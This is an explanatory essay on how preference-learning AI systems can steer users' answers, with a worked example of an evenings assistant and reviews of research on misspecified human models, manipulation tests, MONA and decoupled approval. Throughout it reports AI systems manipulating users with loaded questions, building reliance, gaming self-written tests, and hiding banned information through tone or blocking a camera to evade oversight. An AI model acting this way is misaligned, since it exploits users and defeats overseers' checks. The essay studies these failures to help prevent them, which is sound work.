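A designer may not need to eliminate slack if it is small. The learner gains from shaping an answer only if the slack exceeds the drawbacks of doing so, such as the time it takes or the chance that an annoyed user leaves. The slack is the shift in answers multiplied by the gap in value, so it is small if either is small. To the evenings assistant, the 1-point shift that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of covert argument would be worth only 0.09, and the 21-point shift after one open conversation would be worth 1.87.

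The designer can also reduce the gap in value by limiting how reliable the model assumes any answer to be.

| Assumed reliability of calm answers | Value after E | Value after H | Slack | What the assistant serves after H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | Shows |
| 70% | 7.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | Shows |
| 91% | 9.1 | 0.91 | 4.91 | Lessons |
| 99% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 5.35 | Lessons |

Capping the assumed reliability at 70% cuts the slack by more than half, from 5.35 to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. But after someone asks for piano lessons, the assistant still gives E a probability of 30%. Shows are then worth 0.3 × 10 = 3 and lessons only 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so it serves shows. An honest request for lessons changes what the assistant does only if the assumed reliability exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, and at that level the slack is back up to 4.9. The assistant also still asks the loaded question under the cap,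 because that scores 6.6 at 70% reliability, compared with 5.0 for keeping people hurried and 4.2 for asking neutrally.

The cap works better when the two preferences are about equally easy to satisfy. If lessons were worth 8 instead of 1, the assistant would act on honest answers at any reliability above about 56%. A 70% cap would allow this, and the slack would be only 0.84. So capping reliability is a reasonable precaution when a learner has little to gain from one answer over another, but it helps much less when the learner has a strong incentive to shape answers.

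A designer who measures slack by testing typical interactions will also tend to underestimate it. Slack is the largest gain available from anything the learner can do, and a learner that maximizes its score will look for that gain. If a hundred ways of asking the question have almost no effect and one has a large effect, the slack is large even though the average effect is small.

### Small errors in the model

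Some error in the model is unavoidable, so designers need to know whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in what the learner infers. Most research on this concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behavior. The favorable guarantee that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, under certain conditions, can be written as:

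$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the human model}$$

The model's error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the person's actual choice probabilities are from those the model predicts. The constant *c* measures how quickly the fit worsens as the reward function moves away from the best one. The main condition is roughly that raising an option's reward never makes the person less inclined to choose it. The researchers found a simple navigation task in which this condition fails, even though it sounds like common sense.

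The researchers tested the idea with simulated people who were short-sighted or overconfident, and with ten real people who played a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward kept shrinking as the researchers gradually moved the model from near-perfect play towards the way people actually played.

The average in the formula covers the situations people actually encounter, so a learner that steers people into different situations can raise it. For loaded questions, the evenings assistant's model diverges from what people do by about 2.7. If one question in a hundred is loaded and the model is accurate for the rest, the average error is about 0.03 and the guarantee is fairly tight. If the assistant learns to ask only loaded questions, the average rises to 2.7. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note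 that earlier work on modeling people's mistakes assumes that the way people behave is fixed over time, which leaves out a learner that changes it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also prove that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a person's behavior can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still lead the learner to a badly wrong reward function. In their proof, the person is biased at exactly the actions the learner observes. They consider this unlikely in practice because only an adversary would arrange it. That is a good reason to discount the result for a learner that passively watches people, but a weaker one for a learner that chooses which answers to collect and gains from mistakes in its favor.

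*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) identifies which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model will still identify the best course of action if the person chooses the best option more often than any other. The neutral question easily meets this condition, but the loaded one doesn't, because people who want piano lessons answer E nine times out of ten. If a milder nudge changed fewer than half of their answers, the learner would still work out what they want if it could ask often enough.

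If the learner needs to rank all courses of action, not just find the best one, the Boltzmann model tolerates only one kind of error, a single wrong value of β used everywhere. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that this error only rescales the inferred reward. It also finds that the reward function inferred from a person who is slightly mistaken about their objective works about as well in new settings as the person would. Neither result covers a rule that assigns a high β to calm situations and a low β to hurried ones, because the rule may be right about one kind of situation and wrong about the other.

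Skalse and Abate (2024) reach a more pessimistic conclusion in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that for any model in which behavior varies smoothly with reward, including the Boltzmann model, very different reward functions can produce almost identical behavior, so any error in the model, however small, can lead to a large mistake. Even a tiny error about how steeply people discount the future can have this effect. They also criticize the distance measure that Hong, Bhatia and Dragan use, because two reward functions can be close by that measure and still rank all courses of action in opposite orders.

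The two groups disagree less than it seems, because one considers typical cases and the other considers worst cases. Some of the worst cases may also do little harm. Someone who barely prefers shows behaves almost exactly like someone who barely prefers lessons, so a small error can reverse the inferred preference, but neither person loses much if the assistant gets it wrong. Small errors that a learner can exploit repeatedly are more dangerous.

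Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) construct such a case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People often choose things as a means to something else, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them to stay healthy. A learner that assumes people value whatever they choose for its own sake will conclude that this person enjoys vegetables. In the paper's example, an agent can wait in an ordinary state worth 0, then pass through an unpleasant step worth −1 to reach a valuable goal, which sends it back to the ordinary state for a long wait.

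Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent can reach it about once every 100 steps, for an average of about 1 per step. If the learned reward function mistakenly gives the intermediate state a value of 5, a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent can earn 5 per step by staying there forever. The person then gets −1 per step, the worst possible average. Marklund and colleagues prove their result only for this example, though they point to a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder instead of finishing the level.

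Trusting deliberate choices could make this kind of mistake more likely, because people who deliberate tend to think about consequences. Someone who calmly chooses to practice scales for an hour probably hopes to play well one day. A learner that treats the choice as almost conclusive evidence that they enjoy scales might keep scheduling scales and never move on to actual pieces.

### What a designer would have to know

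A hand-written model can leave nothing to exploit if the designer can list everything the learner can do before people answer, and knows how each action affects their answers and preferences. This is conceivable for an assistant that asks a few fixed questions on a random schedule. The designer could test each question on tasks where people's goals are already known, although the results might not carry over to goals people choose for themselves. No practical list covers an assistant that can say anything, at any time, to someone it has known for years. Its designer should assume the model leaves some slack, estimate how large it is compared with what the assistant would lose by exploiting it, and repeat the estimate whenever the assistant gains a new ability.

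## How can a learner help people choose well without steering them?

A designer who can't remove all the slack from a rationality model can still try to identify which influences are harmful and reduce what the learner gains from them. Banning the acts themselves would prevent too much good help, because a good assistant also calms people down, informs them and gives them time. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that prompts someone to stand up. The agent is helping if it does this because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploiting them if it does this mainly to satisfy an insurer's rules.

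An assistant can't avoid influencing people altogether. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that people often form their preferences when someone asks about them, so asking is itself an intervention. But that doesn't excuse every choice of wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated 2026) offers the analogy of a crowded subway car, where passengers can't help bumping into each other but aren't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door.

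### Would the answer change if something else were easier to provide?

In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong suggests checking whether people's final values depend sensitively on the AI's initial goals. If an assistant is only finding out what people want, making piano lessons easier to provide shouldn't make more people ask for them.

A designer could run this check on the evenings assistant by swapping the rewards, so that lessons are worth 10 and shows 1. Suppose the assistant can also ask a question that favors lessons, perhaps about what the person would be proud of in a year, and 90% of calm people respond by asking for lessons.

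| Plan | Score when shows are worth 10 and lessons 1 | Score when shows are worth 1 and lessons 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Calm, neutral question | 3.66 | 7.23 |
| Calm, question favoring shows | 9.01 | 1.88 |
| Calm, question favoring lessons | 1.88 | 9.01 |

The assistant calms people down in both cases, but it changes its wording to favor whichever preference earns it more reward, so the test correctly identifies the wording as the problem.

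Armstrong also found a case that the test misses. An AI might turn someone into a yes-man who agrees to anything it suggests, which helps the AI whichever preference is easiest to satisfy. Swapping the rewards would not change how the AI behaved during the months it spent building up that deference. A designer would see a difference only when the AI suggested something.

The test can also flag honest advice. If the only piano teacher in town has retired, the assistant should say so, and some people will then sensibly ask for shows instead. Their answers depend on what is easy to provide, but only because they have learned something true.

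### Does a search for information explain the choice?

Another test, from Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation*, is whether the learner chose a particular influence in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Someone who shares news stories mainly to show which group they belong to fails this test, however carefully they choose the stories. The test doesn't require an AI system to have intentions. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* argues that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, and that what a system optimizes for can explain its influence.

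According to the evenings assistant's model, the loaded and neutral questions are equally informative when people are calm, so information can't explain why the assistant prefers the loaded one, though higher expected reward can. Its reason for calming people is no better, since it would have kept them hurried if it could ask only the neutral question.

A bad motive can still lead to a good act. Suppose lessons are worth 10 and shows 1, and the assistant has no question that favors lessons. It will ask the neutral question because that question leads more people to ask for lessons, which is the kind of motive the test is meant to catch. But the neutral question is also best for the person, with a true value of 7.26, compared with 0.97 for the question that favors shows.

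Seeking information can also do harm, for example when an agent interrogates someone forcefully or calms them with a friendly chat that also biases their answers.

### Does the person endorse the influence?

A designer could let the person judge whether the influence is acceptable, but would have to decide when to ask. Carroll and colleagues describe someone with health problems who tells an assistant to help them eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximize future satisfaction might learn that soothing the person's worries works better than encouraging good habits. The person then eats badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. They endorse the influence afterwards, though it would have horrified them at the start.

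Asking beforehand causes the opposite problem. Someone who endorses unhealthy thought patterns when they start using a therapy chatbot may want it to encourage those patterns, even if they would later have questioned them.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting how dissatisfied people are with the whole course of events when they look back on it with their final preferences. The result depends on when the designer chooses to ask them. For example, someone might be happy after a week of watching shows but regret a year of it.

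Requiring people to endorse an influence both before and after it would rule out the soothing assistant, but also help that people appreciate only once it has worked. It could still permit influence that the person never understands. Someone might agree to a quick chat about their evening and be glad of it later without learning that nine in ten people give the same answer after that chat. If the assistant had to disclose this first, many of the people who want lessons would probably decline the chat.

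*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly points out that when people's moral judgments shift over time, some shifts may come from people working out what they believe and others may be noise. A designer has to know the cause of a shift before deciding whether an AI system should follow it, and knowing when someone endorsed the new judgment doesn't reveal that cause.

### Does the influence bypass reasoning?

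Philosophers often say that manipulation bypasses or undermines a person's reasoning, and AI researchers use similar definitions, including the one in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Hypothetical forms of subliminal advertising would clearly qualify, but if manipulation had to bypass reasoning as completely as they would, ordinary guilt trips would not count. A looser definition treats manipulation as hidden influence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, most of us would call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative even though people usually notice them.

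The loaded question is hard to classify by this test. The person hears the whole question, and a long week is a relevant reason to want a restful evening. But the person may not notice how strongly the reminder affects their answer.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) describes a politician who privately doubts that God exists but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The voters reason well from what they hear, and the politician depends on this, yet he has plausibly manipulated them. Gorin concludes that someone can manipulate a person using only good reasons or sound arguments.

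He also describes a doctor who exploits a framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that fits her own considered judgment. A rule against exploiting such biases would forbid this, even though she can't reach that decision by reasoning alone at the time.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) confirms that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. The tests are more useful together because they fail on different cases. Building up deference in a yes-man would fail Klenk's test because it reveals no reasons to him, while telling people that the piano teacher has retired would pass. Swapping the rewards is the easiest check to automate, and a designer could use it to decide which behavior to examine more closely. But no test changes what the learner gains from shaping people's answers, so designers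 also need to weaken its incentive to do so.

### Objectives for preferences that change

Carroll and colleagues start from the standard model of sequential decisions, in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn rewards. They add a cognitive state, θ, which includes everything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, such as moods and beliefs. The reward for a step becomes *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*), where *s* is the state before the action *a* and *s′* is the state after it. The agent's actions can change θ, so the designer has to decide which of the person's cognitive states to use when scoring each step.

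Bob's reactions to the conspiracy theories, for example, add up to −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that maximizes this total converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead. No policy is best by both his original standards and his standards after conversion, because the system should never show him the theories by the first and always show them by the second.

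Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose whose evaluation counts:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person as they end up | Converts Bob even when planning only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | The person as they started | Keeps a convert converted, even if he would have changed his mind |
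| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help people improve on that course, and can still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Can still influence people, and makes the system less capable |
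| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | The designer has to know which version is right |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version the person could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Every objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Existing systems resemble some of the riskier objectives. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to maximizing real-time reward, and standard RLHF resembles maximizing final reward, because people judge a response after it has affected them.

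Better mathematics won't settle the choice, because a different story with the same numbers can make a different answer seem right. For example, the same −100 and +100 could describe Bob's experience with a good personal trainer, if he dreaded exercise at first and came to love it.

Unambiguous desirability is the most cautious proposal. It requires every version of the person to rate the system's behavior at least as highly as doing nothing, and then rules out any policy that another acceptable policy improves on. A similar rule for the evenings assistant might protect both people who want shows and people who want lessons from doing worse than they would if everyone got shows. After a neutral question, people who want shows would get them only 99% of the time, so their value would fall from 10 to 9.9. The rule would therefore forbid the question, even though asking it raises the average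 value from 2.96 to 3.63.

Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences should count. But the framework assumes that the designer knows how people's preferences change, which in practice the system would also have to learn.

### Shorter horizons

Shortening a system's planning horizon can remove its incentive to influence people, because the system has less time to influence them and benefit from doing so. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system that maximizes real-time reward always has an incentive to influence someone if it plans far enough ahead and influencing them leads to a higher average reward in the long run.

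Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, calculates where the incentive begins in a model of an AI that can only give advice. The AI earns approval from the user, and users who rely on it more approve of it more. In each round, it can answer as helpfully as possible or give up 0.1 of approval to build reliance. Building reliance from zero adds 0.01 to approval in every later round, and each later round counts 5% less than the one before. Over a session of *n* rounds, one such investment in the first round returns

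$$0.01 \times (0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots + 0.95^{\,n-1})$$

This comes to about 0.097 for 15 rounds and 0.102 for 16. Investing gives up 0.1, so if the system's memory is wiped after each session, the best strategy never builds reliance in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones. If the memory is never wiped and reliance doesn't fade, the AI keeps investing for 64 rounds, until the user follows its advice about 47% of the time.

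Such a reset could stop the evenings assistant from slowly creating a yes-man, but not from asking the loaded question, which works the same evening. Oberman adds that resets don't undo the effects of past steering or restore skills that people have lost through disuse, and that they remove useful continuity. The exact threshold depends on invented numbers, so it shows only that session length can matter as much as the system's goals.

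Short horizons can also encourage influence by leaving out its later harms. Clickbait gets more attention now but makes users trust the recommendations less later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimized for well-being, similarly criticizes RLHF for favoring agreement and validation, even at the expense of the user's longer-term good, when people judge one session at a time.

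*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a training method that is meant to keep the benefits of foresight without letting the system plan for itself. Training reinforces each action only for its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, so actual later outcomes don't affect the action's score.

Of their experiments, the one with programming problems most resembles a learner that shapes its own evidence. A language model received reward first for writing valid and correct tests for a program, and then for writing a program that passed them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivially easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. MONA used the same rewards but didn't let success in the second step reinforce the choice of tests in the first. The measured reward was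 lower, but the programs did better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

MONA would score the evenings assistant's question on whether an overseer expects it to reveal what the person wants and ignore how well the evening goes, so the assistant would no longer gain 5.35 points from the loaded wording. But an overseer who trusted any calm answer would approve of both questions equally, so the designer would still need an overseer who can recognize loaded wording.

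The method also fails if approval depends on results. In another experiment, a model summarized each loan application without mentioning nationality and then decided whether to grant the loan. When the researchers based their approval of each summary on the decision a frozen copy of the model made from it, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone.

MONA doesn't prevent manipulation that earns reward within a single step, such as flattery, and the system still has an incentive to mislead the overseer. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't foresee. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested overseers that had to learn what to approve, using a grid game in which a robot can cheat by blocking a camera. In the best of these runs, the robot never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% when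 approval was perfect. This was a small pilot with far less training than the original, and Heath attributes the failures to undertraining, so it is still unclear how much imperfect approval hurts performance.

### Separating the question from the payoff

A designer could also split the assistant into one part that asks people what they want and another that provides it, and reward the first part only for accuracy. The first part's reward would then not increase just because more people asked for shows.

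*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) uses a related idea in training. The system picks one action to carry out and independently picks another for a person to judge, then learns only from the judgment. If a chatbot's reply puts a user in a generous mood, the higher rating goes to whichever reply the user is judging, so training doesn't particularly favor the reply that caused the mood. The method doesn't help when the bias lies in the wording of the request for feedback.

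Separation removes the evenings assistant's reason to prefer the loaded question but gives it no reason to avoid that question. If the designer measured accuracy with the existing rationality model, both calm questions would look equally good. An asking part that chose between them at random would achieve an average true value of 3.18, compared with 2.73 from always asking the loaded question and 3.63 from never asking it. To do better, the designer would have to check answers independently, for example on tasks where people's goals are already known.

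The loan experiment shows how easily the separation can fail. The frozen copy of the model gained nothing from the summaries, but the part that wrote them still learned to influence the copy because its own score depended on the copy's decision. Complete separation can also waste people's time. If the part that asks questions ignores what the assistant can provide, it might spend ten minutes calming someone down to settle a question that makes no difference to their evening.

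*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) keeps the system whole and changes its objective. The designer marks something as delicate, such as a user's preferences, and the objective ignores any benefit the system gets by changing it. In a simple simulation, the agent passed up opportunities to change the delicate part of its environment but still adapted when something else changed it. The method also removed the incentive to manipulate users in a simulated recommender system. However, the same experiment showed that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee safety in an unstable environment, because a system can change people's preferences without an incentive to do so.

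### Uncertainty about which situations to trust

The learner could also be unsure which situations to trust, so no single marker would make an answer nearly conclusive. Suppose the evenings assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that answers to the neutral question are 99% accurate, and a 50% chance that they are no better than coin flips. If someone asks for lessons, the assistant still thinks there is a 25.5% chance that they want shows. The expected value is then 2.55 for shows and 0.75 for lessons, so it serves shows.

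Uncertainty therefore has the same drawback as a cap on reliability. The assistant acts on a request for lessons only if it is at least 83% sure that it can trust the question. Below that, doubt about the evidence lets it do whatever is easiest.

Uncertainty about which situations are reliable is more useful if it changes what the assistant does when a person's answers differ between situations. Someone might ask for lessons after a neutral question and for shows after a loaded one. An assistant with a fixed rule accepts whichever answer it collected, whereas an uncertain one could show the person both and let them decide. But it needs a rule for doing this instead of maximizing its expected reward, and the person's final choice may depend on how it presents the conflict. The designer also still has to decide how much to trust each situation at first.

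### Learning people's biases from data

If designers can't write down how people err, a learner might discover it from examples. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to imitate how simulated people planned routes on a grid. Some of these people were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and others misjudged risks. The researchers then used the trained networks to infer which squares each person valued.

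Even this required assuming that each simulated person planned in the same way across tasks. The learner also either saw some tasks in which it knew the person's goal, or began by assuming that people plan nearly perfectly and adjusted from there.

| What the learner did | Share of available reward it achieved, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect planning | 67% |
| Assumed Boltzmann planning | 80% |
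| Learned biases, starting from near-perfect planning | 86% |
| Learned biases, with some goals known | 90% |
| Learned biases with neither assumption | 3% |

Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the last row shows how badly it fails without a link between behavior and preference. The neural network was also a poor substitute for exact planning. When the simulated people planned perfectly, exact calculations achieved 98% of the available reward and the learned models about 87%. Shah and colleagues conclude that designers need both data and known facts about human bias. They tested only simulated people, who are probably much more consistent across tasks than real people.

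A well-understood bias can even make behavior more informative. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person stands near a hole with a reward in each of two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their move doesn't show which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which does reveal their preference. A learner that trusted only rational behavior would discard this evidence.

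For the evenings assistant, the known-goals method could reveal that answers to the loaded question are almost no evidence of what people want. If the assistant took this into account when interpreting answers, it would no longer gain from asking the question. But the same data also shows which wording influences people most.

Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* that an AI is more dangerous if it knows people's irrationalities than if it knows their values. An AI that knows only people's values has to offer them something they want, while one that knows only their irrationalities can exploit them and give nothing in return.

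They illustrate this with a simulated recommender system that earns reward when a user watches a video to the end. Users are more likely to finish videos that match their preferences, and videos that use tricks that work on them, such as cliffhangers. A system with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else, with an average value of −2.4. A system that picked the video each user would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, for an average value of about +3. Systems that started with information about users' preferences did less harm at first than those that started with information about their weaknesses, but became more harmful as they learned the weaknesses from what people watched.

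The simulation shows how valuable knowledge of bias is to a system that profits from influence. It doesn't show that this knowledge is harmful in itself, because the researchers chose the numbers that determine whether a video is worth watching, and the harmful systems had a bad goal from the start. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) also raises the concern that assistants that learn individual users' biases and vulnerabilities could work out which framings are most likely to overcome each person's resistance.

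Gorman and Armstrong recommend learning values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behavior. This is hard to do because a learner needs some model of people's errors to interpret their behavior, and once it has learned their values, it can predict much of what they will do. A designer could instead give the bias model to the part of the assistant that interprets answers and withhold it from the part that words the questions. That would help only if the reward for the part that words the questions did not depend on the answers, because otherwise it could rediscover the same biases by trial and error.
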